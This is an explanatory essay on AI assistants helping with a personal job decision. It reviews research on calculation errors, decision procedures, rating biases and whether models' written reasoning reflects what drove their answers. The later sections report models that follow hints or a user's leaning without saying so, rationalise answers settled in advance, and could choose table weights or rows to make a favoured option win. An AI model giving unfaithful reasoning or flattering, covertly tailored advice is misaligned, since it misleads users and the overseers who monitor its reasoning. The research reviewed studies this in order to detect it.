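
Larger models make far fewer arithmetic errors. In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 to reason in a format called question-option-criteria. The model states the question, lists the options and criteria, weights each criterion, scores each option, and adds up the weighted scores. The largest model produced the worked examples for training. Jansen then gave each trained model 100 new made-up decisions and checked its calculations. Another model, Gemini Flash Lite 3.1, compared each model's answers from before and after training.

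| Model size (billions of parameters) | Decisions with every calculation correct | Option totals correct | Decisions where the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 100 | 4% | 98 of 100 |
| 2 | 15 of 100 | 64% | 87 of 100 |
| 4 | 65 of 100 | 89% | 82 of 100 |
| 9 | 87 of 100 | 97% | 79 of 100 |
| 27 | 95 of 100 | 99% | 61 of 100 |

The smallest model got almost every sum wrong, so correct calculation can't explain why the judge preferred its new answers in 98 out of 100 cases. The small models may have improved just by imitating a much larger one, and Jansen did not train any on the larger model's ordinary reasoning for comparison. The 27-billion-parameter model, which learned from its own examples, improved the least. The decisions had no correct answers, so the last column shows only which reply another model chose.

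A model can add up the scores correctly and still recommend a lower-scoring option. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from emergency medicine in which a model calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then recommended the second.

Software can prevent both kinds of slip. A spreadsheet will add up the user's table correctly every time, and so will an assistant that writes and runs a few lines of code. She should still check that the program uses her weights. The quality of the ranking then depends on the numbers that go in.

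### Holding the model to a procedure

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, built an early system that leaves the final calculation to ordinary software. In one of their tests, a farmer in California wants to know which fruit to plant next year to earn the most. The system works in four steps:

1. The model names unknown factors that could affect the result, such as drought, and a few possible values for each.
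2. It rates how likely each value is, in words from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the software turns these ratings into probabilities.
3. The software draws random combinations of the values and pairs them with the fruits. The model ranks small batches of these pairs by how well they would serve the farmer's goal, and a standard statistical method turns the rankings into numerical utilities.
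4. The software averages the utilities for each fruit and picks the highest.

The average in the last step is the expected utility of an alternative a:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) u(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, and u(s, a) is the utility of choosing a in that state. If the chance of a drought is 30%, and planting apples has a utility of 0.2 in a drought and 0.6 otherwise, the expected utility of planting apples is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

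Liu and colleagues gave the system an official fruit market report from September 2021, along with that year's prices and yields, and checked its choice against the next year's figures. In a second test, the system saw two years of monthly share prices and had to pick the stock that would gain most in December 2023. Using GPT-4, it chose correctly in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. When there were many fruits to choose from, GPT-4 without the procedure often did worse than random guessing because its choices followed the tone of the market report.

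These gains come from a narrow test. Each set of 120 problems covered every possible choice among two or more of the same seven fruits or stocks. A model that picked the highest-earning fruit whenever it was an option would get 63 problems right, or 52.5%. If it also picked the second-highest earner whenever the highest was missing, it would get another 31 right and reach 78%. A score of 73% may therefore reflect a good guess about one or two fruits in a single year.

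It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. In a smaller run, Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for every value. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, while Claude 3's fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. For GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare the fruits under many conditions.

Chen and colleagues found no such advantage with the next model, GPT-4o. Two versions of the procedure averaged 31% and 35% across fruits and stocks, below the 39% GPT-4o scored when asked directly. DecisionFlow, the Chen group's own system, averaged 71%. The group was testing a competitor's method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Still, we evidently can't assume that a procedure that helps one model will help its successor.

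DecisionFlow has the model list the features of each option, score how much each feature matters, drop the minor ones, and build a formula from the rest. Three people checked every step in 80 cases and found that scoring and dropping features was the least accurate step. The model gave some features the wrong value and dropped others that mattered. The equivalent in the user's table would be misjudging the startup's security or leaving it out.

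The check that *LAMDA* runs on its influence diagrams can catch structural errors, such as an outcome that depends on itself. It can't show whether the startup's chance of survival is 55% or 75%, because both numbers fit the same diagram.

### Tests with a correct answer

The farmer's problem has a correct answer because the researchers set the goal of earning as much as possible and could look up the next year's prices. The user has to supply her own goal, and she will never find out how the jobs she turned down would have gone. Results like those for DeLLMa are therefore evidence about whether a model can estimate consequences, but much weaker evidence about whether it can judge what those consequences are worth to her.

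To compare models' judgements with people's, Liu and colleagues and five volunteers judged which outcome in each of 412 pairs better served the stated goal. Three models agreed with them 65–68% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another (67%). That is a reasonable result when everyone is trying to maximise a farmer's revenue. But two people can disagree about whether a raise is worth giving up an evening for without either being wrong, so a model that agrees with most people could still be wrong about the user.

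Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to a personal choice, because the correct answer depended on a value supplied in the instructions. In 200 medical triage cases, mostly military, the model had to choose whom to help while giving one value either a high or a low priority, as instructed. If fairness had a high priority, for example, the model was supposed to consider only medical need, but if fairness had a low priority, it could favour people from its own unit or of higher status.

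Without any such instruction, GPT-4o picked the high option in 85.5% of cases. When told to choose the low option, it did so in only 22% of cases when answering directly and 47% when reasoning step by step. DecisionFlow raised this to 68%. The model followed instructions to choose the high option about 90% of the time, whichever method it used. The procedure seems to have helped the model apply a value that went against its usual choice, which is what a user with unusual priorities would need. Developers may have intended some of the resistance, since companies train models not to favour people for their status. Each case involved only one value, so the model did not have to weigh competing values.

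The analytic hierarchy process, the ranking procedure that Smith and von Winterfeldt criticise, has had less success. The user compares criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and the procedure turns the answers into weights and checks them for contradictions. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) tested four small models using the procedure on 60 legal questions with known answers, such as what kind of trademark "Salt" is for packets of sodium chloride (a generic one).

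GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% of questions correctly without the procedure. A single prompt describing all the steps raised this to 78.3% (three more correct answers), and a team of automatically created agents raised it to 81.7% (five more). Two other versions lowered its score. The three other models did worse with every version tested on them, so the procedure helped in only two of 14 comparisons. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that their method significantly improves agreement with experts.

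The questions were an odd choice for this procedure because weights are useful when a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. "Salt" is generic because it names the product, and no other merit can compensate for that. Pairs of law students also struggled with the same kinds of questions. They produced 20 sets of criteria and comparisons, and the researchers discarded 12 as invalid or inconsistent.

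Han and colleagues also had two of the models rank ten universities and compared the results with published league tables. The procedure moved GPT-4o-mini closer to the QS ranking and further from the U.S. News one, and moved a small Qwen model in the opposite direction on both. This comparison measures how well a model reproduces the weights chosen by each table's compiler. A student who cares mainly about small classes would want a different order, and a model that gave her that order would score worse.

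### One impression in several cells

A rater shows a halo effect when an overall impression influences scores that should be separate. For example, a teacher who admires an essay may give both its grammar and its argument higher marks than they deserve. In a consequence table, an assistant influenced by the user's excitement about the startup could score that option highly on every row that leaves room for judgement.

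Suppose she adds two objectives to her table, learning and good colleagues, each with 20% of the weight. The original three objectives share the other 60% in the same proportions as before, so they contribute 36 points to staying, 24 to the startup and 39 to the larger firm. She would learn the most at the startup and the least in her present job. Her present colleagues are the best of the three groups, and the startup's founders are hard to work with. The larger firm is halfway between the other two on both objectives.

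| | Stay | Startup | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, evenings and security | 36 | 24 | 39 |
| Learning | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Colleagues, judged separately | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **56** | **44** | **59** |
| Colleagues, scored like learning | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| **Total with the halo** | **36** | **64** | **59** |

The startup now ranks first because a single impression determined the scores in two rows of the table. The effect is similar to counting a means objective twice, but here the objectives are sound and the error is in the scores.

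Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 models that scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam on five separate skills. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main tests before collecting any data. A statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay, the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each skill. If the parts of a rater's scores left over after this adjustment rose and fell together across skills, that was evidence of halo. The average correlation among these leftovers was 0.26, with models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

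In the planned comparison, the models appeared to show more halo than trained human raters, but the humans had graded different essays, in English. When Sunkavalli had the models grade English essays under the same headings as the humans, the difference reversed. On one set of essays, the models' correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because this check came after the main result was known. There is no good evidence that models show more halo than trained people, though both show a fair amount.

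When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This test was also a later addition. An assistant could easily copy the method by scoring all three jobs on learning in one request and on colleagues in another, without seeing the first set of scores.

Essay scoring is only indirect evidence about consequence tables. A well-organised essay is often well argued too, so a rater who lets one score influence another may still be roughly right. But a job with higher pay often offers less free time or security. Halo could therefore do more harm in a table of jobs, by hiding the trade-offs that the table is supposed to show.

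### Strict raters and changing versions

The same audit found that some models mark much more strictly than others. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points lower. Yet all 12 models agreed about equally well with the humans on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

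A model's strictness doesn't affect the ranking if the same model scores every job in a row of the table. If an assistant marks all three jobs 20 points too low on colleagues, and that row has 20% of the weight, every total drops by 4 points and the ranking stays the same. But if someone asks one assistant about the startup and another about the larger firm, the difference between the totals may reflect how strictly each assistant scores rather than how good the jobs are.

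A model update can have the same effect. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. If the user scored her present job in spring and the startup in summer, after an update like this, the startup could look worse only because the model had changed. Scoring all the options together, with one model, avoids the problem.

Asking the same model several times and averaging its scores does not correct for strictness. Most of the models gave nearly the same score each time, so repetition made a biased score more stable but no more accurate. Three matching answers mainly show that the assistant is consistent, though a user might reasonably take them as confirmation that the score is right.

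### The order of the rows

The order in which a prompt lists the criteria also affects the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models rate 96 stories on six criteria, such as surprise and coherence, and 400 summaries of news articles on four. They changed only the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's scores depended significantly on its place in the list. The gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring places averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.8.

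On a five-point scale, 0.8 points is a fifth of the distance from worst to best. If the shift were the same for every job, it wouldn't change the ranking, just as uniform strictness wouldn't. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't compare rankings of competing texts under different orders of the criteria.

The researchers also tested the order of score descriptions. Many rating prompts describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the researchers shuffled those descriptions. They then compared the rankings from the usual order with rankings averaged over ten orders. The top-ranked of four competing texts changed in 15–41% of cases. This happened even with the model that had the least bias on average, because small random changes can reverse a close contest.

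Neither telling the models to ignore the order nor having them reason step by step helped much. Giving them worked examples of a text at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. This is similar to how an analyst states the worst and best levels before asking for a swing weight. For models with a strong bias, averaging over a few random orders also brought the scores closer to human ratings, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five orders.

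### Vague objectives

A vaguely defined row leaves more room for irrelevant cues to affect a model's ratings. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) studied models that label business texts for researchers. Small changes in the prompt's wording, the context, the definition of what to measure or the choice of model shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They argue that when a definition is vague, a model may instead judge surface features, such as fluent writing or promotional language.

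This is also indirect evidence, since labelling a company's documents for research differs from advising one person. But the startup's recruitment page will be full of promotional language, and an assistant filling in a row headed "quality of the opportunity" has little else to go on. A famous employer's name might have a similar effect. A user could guard against both by calling the jobs A, B and C and pasting in only the facts about each. It would also help to replace the vague heading with something she can check, such as how many people she would manage or how often she would learn a new skill.

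The rows in her original table leave little room for halo or order effects, because a salary of 95,000 is halfway between 80,000 and 110,000 whoever does the scoring. An assistant can help most with those rows by finding the facts and giving a source for each. To estimate her chance of still having the startup job in two years, it could look up how long similar companies last and how much money this one has left, then give a range instead of a single number. She should score the row for building something from nothing herself, because the assistant can describe what she would do in each job, but only she can say how close each comes to what she has in mind.

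## Does the written analysis show what decided the recommendation?

An assistant that recommends the startup will usually give reasons, and perhaps a table. The user is likely to read these as an account of how the assistant reached its recommendation. But something else, such as the excitement in her message, can determine the recommendation, and a language model can still write reasons for it.

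Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Accurate reasoning can still be unfaithful. The startup may well pay 30,000 more, but if the assistant would have told a reluctant user to stay in her job, the extra pay did not decide the advice. This matters to the user because a raise from her present employer should change the recommendation if pay decided it, but if her excitement did, the assistant might only find other reasons for the same advice.

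Most of the research is about the chain of thought a model writes before its answer. Many recent models write it in a separate passage that the user may never see.

### The same question with and without a hint

Researchers can't look up what determined a model's answer, so they change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

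Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

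*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam and science questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed their answer, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, but Young's hints were blunter and the judge's standard was looser. A second way of scoring the same replies raised the overall average to 82.6%. The percentages therefore depend a good deal on the hints and the scoring method.

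Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation. Advice on a job offer is more like the last two cases, because the user has an opinion and the assistant may already have endorsed it by the tenth message.

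The answer the user sees can be even less informative than the hidden reasoning. For a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched each separately for words connected with the hint. When a model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. A word like "consistent" can turn up for other reasons, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

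Mentioning a factor in the analysis doesn't prove that it influenced the recommendation, either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined whether a model's acknowledgment of a cue from an authority correlated with the cue's effect on its answer, as measured inside the model. The correlation was almost exactly zero across about 30 reasoning passages, but that sample is too small to settle the question.

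### When the hint is the user's own outlook

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used hints that were more like a user's leaning. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and gave 15 open-weight models evidence of the user's outlook, for example that she is liberal or conservative. Some prompts summarized the outlook briefly. In others, the model had to infer it from material such as emails, notes or browsing history. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

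Between 43% and 58% of the answers took the side the user would prefer, depending on how the model received evidence of her outlook. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind those answers included a decision to tailor the reply to the user. Mentioning her outlook was not enough. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when they had to infer the outlook, and also less often when it came from a tool.

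Some answers may have matched the user's side by coincidence, since a model that always took the same side would match half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence.

People don't usually ask an assistant outright to favour one option. A user might only mention that she has drafted her resignation, leaving the assistant to infer that she wants to join the startup. These results suggest that the assistant is then less likely to mention in its reasoning that it adjusted the advice to suit her than if she had asked it to, and even less likely if it found the draft by searching her files.

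Asking the models to disclose more did not reliably help. The researchers told them to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models, but in four of them mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common for user messages.

### Motivated or merely aligned

If the user leans towards the startup and the assistant recommends it, her leaning may have caused the recommendation, or the assistant may have favoured the startup anyway. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) sorts models' answers into categories that separate these cases.

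| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same as without the hint |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

A resistant answer is easy to recognise because it goes against the hint. Motivated and aligned answers both agree with the hint, and the reasoning that precedes them can look equally sound. The only direct way to tell these two apart is to ask again without the hint.

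The researchers tested three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They gave the models a hint, which was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted into the conversation as though the model had already given it, or a label hidden in the formatting. The inserted answer, which the model then had to explain, produced the most cases of motivated reasoning.

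The kind of question mattered too. The models switched to the hinted option much more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, where they often kept their original answer. A wrong answer in algebra tends to conflict with the working, while a commonsense question has several defensible options, so it is easier to write a plausible case for any of them. A choice between jobs is less constrained than either, so a leaning probably has at least as much room to influence the answer, although the experiment did not include requests for advice.

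Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on the models' activations to detect motivated answers, using only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. One set of probes read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Given one motivated case and one other case, these probes scored the motivated one higher 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At separating motivated from aligned answers, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that was given the complete reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

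In one test, Qwen answered exam questions that came with an expert's hint. A probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Recovering the hint with a probe doesn't prove that the model used it, because probes could often do so even when the model had resisted the hint.

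The early probes are far from certain, but they show that a model's tendency to follow a hint is partly set before it writes any reasons.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In some tasks, a model's answer is almost entirely settled before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions and trained probes to predict the final answer from activations just before the reasoning began. They also measured how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The table gives averages across the five models. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

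| Task | Probe score before any reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Answers to the logic problems were the hardest to predict, probably because the models worked out much of the answer while writing. Judgements of social behaviour, which are the most similar to personal advice, were almost perfectly predictable, and the reasoning did not make them more accurate.

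An answer can still change even if a probe can predict it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The models followed the flawed reasoning even though they hadn't needed any reasoning to reach their original answers.

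The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and in the larger models it did so far more often than a random push of the same size. The models tended either to invent a fact that supported the new answer, as when one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or to state the correct facts and draw a conclusion that did not follow from them. The push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have partly changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. In a single test on a model trained to reason at length, the push rarely changed the answer, so these results may not apply to the assistants people use now.

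It is fine to know an answer before explaining it. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may explain the diagnosis very well afterwards, but the patient can't assume that the doctor would have changed it if one of the stated reasons had been false.

### Steps that make no difference

One can test that assumption by removing a reason. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer for some of these models.

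| Model | Is a film review positive? | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning mode) | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when its steps rarely matter and it does not improve accuracy. They credit the high figures of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The differences between models are large, but the evidence for that cause is weaker. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and the researchers classed it as lacking such training based on its behavior in the test. Nemotron-Ultra, which they also classed as lacking such training, scored 88.7% on mathematics.

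A sentence can also be removable because another sentence serves the same purpose. Two complete arguments for the same answer are enough to make every single sentence dispensable so, contrary to the researchers' reply, GPT-5.4 would not need a thousand separate lines of argument to explain a figure of 0.1%. Kimi solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting any one sentence almost never changed the answer. The reasoning as a whole was essential, even though a reader could not have picked out one sentence that decided the answer.

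So if the assistant lists five reasons for joining the startup, and the user discovers that one is false, the assistant may well still recommend joining. The other four reasons may be enough to justify that, or none of the five may have had much influence on the recommendation. Asking for a fuller justification probably won't tell her which. When told to explain why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote more steps, but the share that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

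### What imperfect reasoning is still good for

In the same experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote some film reviews with a single clear signal and others with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For the conflicting reviews, the share of steps that mattered rose from 3% to 35% for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS. Models seem to rely more on what they have written when they have to weigh one consideration against another, as a choice between higher pay and free evenings requires.

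The logic problems in the study by Cox and colleagues also suggest that when a model can't find the answer in one step, it has to work through the problem in writing, and the text then records some of that work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into written reasoning and follows their effects, likewise links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

Reasoning can also be useful without being a complete record. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, argue that someone monitoring a model only needs its reasoning to be a good guide to the behaviour that matters. For instance, a user might notice that the assistant keeps returning to how excited she sounds, even if it never writes that her excitement decided the recommendation.

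It is less clear how much seeing the reasoning helps a judge detect tailored advice. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge from a transcript whether a model had adapted its answer to the user's outlook. Given one adapted answer and one other answer, it ranked them correctly a little over 70% of the time. Adding the reasoning improved this by one or two percentage points when the outlook was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when it came from a tool. GPT-4o mini, a weaker judge, gained two to three points in both cases, so most of what either judge could detect was already visible in the answer.

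Choosing between the three jobs is hard because a model has to balance several things. Unlike a hard algebra problem, though, the choice has no single right answer. Careful reasoning can lead to any of the three jobs, depending on how much weight the model gives each factor. The model may therefore really use its reasoning to reach a recommendation, even if that reasoning started from the user's leaning.

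### Reported weights and the weights in use

A written decision analysis should, above all, report faithfully how much each objective counted. Researchers can check whether it does by using a model's choices to infer how much weight it gave each objective, as the transplant study did with people's choices.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small models choose between options with four attributes, each low, medium or high, and name the attribute that had mattered most. In one set of problems, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the models chose fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named was the most influential one, according to those weights, in only 61.0% of cases.

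That figure makes the models look worse than they were. In about a fifth of cases, the fitted weights predicted the wrong choice, so the "most influential" attribute favoured the option the model had rejected. Freedman and Toni also looked for the attribute that best explained each model's actual choice. By this measure, disagreement was 11% where one attribute clearly dominated and 42% where the top two were close.

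However, some of the disagreement was real. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the fitted one differed, deleting the fitted attribute from the problem changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for deleting the named one.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for the weights themselves. They invented 100 characters, each facing one type of decision with five attributes. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100, so that a model couldn't answer correctly by using common sense, such as the fact that home buyers like space. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data included the condos Macbeth picked but not his weights.

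To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights from those choices. The inferred weights correlated closely with the random targets, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. The researchers also asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, in separate conversations where it could not see its earlier choices and work out the weights from them.

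| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row shows that an informed guess would have had almost no success. For the training on reports, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 characters who were not in any training, so the models were using whatever weights they already had. The improvement in those rows suggests that the training taught the models something more general than how to recite the weights of characters they were trained on, such as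 Macbeth.

At a correlation of 0.5, the weights an assistant reports account for only a quarter of the variation in the weights it actually used, and at 0.75 they account for a little over half. Suppose the assistant reports that pay counted for more than evenings in its recommendation. If both sets of weights follow a bell curve, the true order matches the reported one about two times in three at a correlation of 0.5 and about three times in four at 0.75, compared with half the time by chance.

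Even this may be too generous for a table of jobs. The random weights could be positive or negative, so some of a model's correlation came from getting the sign right, such as whether Macbeth liked or disliked high ceilings. The user obviously prefers more pay to less, so she needs the weight column to show the relative sizes of several positive numbers. That is a finer distinction, and Plunkett and colleagues did not measure it separately.

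People are not perfectly reliable about this either. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is a correlation of about 0.80. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people explain their judgements with general theories about what usually influences such judgements. On this account, their explanations are accurate when the theory happens to fit and wrong when the real influence is not obvious. The paper also cites experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

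### Looking inward or remembering

Researchers disagree about how the models produced their reports. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models examined their own decision process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that a model learning to choose as Macbeth may also have stored a fact about itself, such as "as Macbeth, I dislike high ceilings", and later simply retrieved it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to introspection. It cites a related experiment in which researchers steered a model's activations to make it take more risks and could still detect the model's awareness of that tendency. The paper takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) follows up the Macbeth experiment and reports that one can measure, without looking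 at what the model writes, whether a self-report is based on the model's own weights.

If a model retrieves a stored description, it will report the weights it normally uses. The user's excitement about the startup might raise the weight on pay in this one conversation, and the stored description would not reflect that change. A model that monitored the decision as it happened could report it. Nobody tested this, because the weights in these experiments were the same in every conversation.

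General statements of principle are an even weaker guide. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a principle, then gave them specific cases. On average, a model's general support for a principle differed by more than 35 percentage points from the share of its choices that fitted it. However, some of the general and specific questions don't quite match. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while its specific version asks the model to play Peter and pick between two women. A model could believe one thing about people in general and choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself.

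### A correct total and honest inputs

A consequence table seems to avoid these difficulties, because the user can follow the arithmetic from the inputs to the total without having to trust an account of what went on inside the model.

Lyu and colleagues used this idea in a method called Faithful CoT. A model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer, so the answer depends only on the program. Young points out that the method suits structured problems but doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that is hard to translate into a program. In a choice between jobs, the open-ended part is deciding which rows the table has, what goes in each cell and how much each row counts. An assistant writes those entries the same way it writes any other text.

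So a total can be correct even if the assistant chose the table's entries to fit a conclusion it had already reached. Suppose the assistant favours the startup, either because of the user's enthusiasm or because of an undisclosed preference of its own, like those that Pradhan and colleagues measured. It gives pay 65% of the weight, evenings 20% and security 15%. The startup now scores 65, the larger firm about 59 and her present job 35. The arithmetic is right, and the recommendation matches the highest total. But she didn't supply the 65% weight, and the assistant may have set it that high only because a lower one would have put another job first.

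An assistant may have settled on its recommendation before writing the analysis, even if the table comes first in the reply. Mirtaheri and Belkin could partly predict whether a model would give in to a hint before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Calculating the total in a spreadsheet doesn't rule this out either, because the total depends on whatever weights someone enters.

Human analysts face the same temptation, and so do their clients, like the students who played down whatever their preferred job lacked. Analysts can guard against it by using swing questions and giving a source for every estimate, so that other people can challenge the inputs.

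A table that an assistant wrote to fit its conclusion is still easier to challenge than a paragraph of reasons. With the scores in the user's table, the startup comes first only if pay has more than 60% of the weight. She can see that the assistant gave pay 65%, remember that she gave it 40% when she answered the swing questions, and put her own number back. The larger firm then comes first, whatever the assistant's reasons for writing 65%.

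She can't tell from the table alone whether her leaning influenced the cells. She could check the way researchers do, by starting a new conversation without the resignation letter or anything else that shows which job she hopes for, asking for the table again, and comparing the two versions row by row. Small differences may be chance, so she should repeat each request a few times. If the startup's estimated chance of lasting two years is usually 75% when she sounds excited and 55% when she doesn't, her excitement is affecting an estimate that should depend only on the startup.

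## How can a structured analysis make a mirrored preference look rigorous?

If an assistant inflates the startup's chance of survival, the user could find the error in the table. But the assistant can also rank the startup first using a table in which every cell is true.

Suppose the user asks for a table before answering any swing questions, so the assistant gives every row the same weight. It also splits pay into salary, bonus, equity and future earnings. The startup is best on all four, her current job is worst and the larger firm is halfway between, so each of these rows gets the same scores that pay had. Evenings and security keep one row each. Pay now takes up four of the six rows, or 67% of the weight, and the startup wins.

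If she had dreaded the move, the assistant could have divided her evenings instead, into exercise, friends, family and rest.

| Rows and weights | Weight on pay | Stay | Startup | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rows, her own weights | 40% | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Three rows, equal weights | 33.3% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Pay divided into four, equal weights | 66.7% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Evenings divided into four, equal weights | 16.7% | 83.3 | 16.7 | 70.8 |

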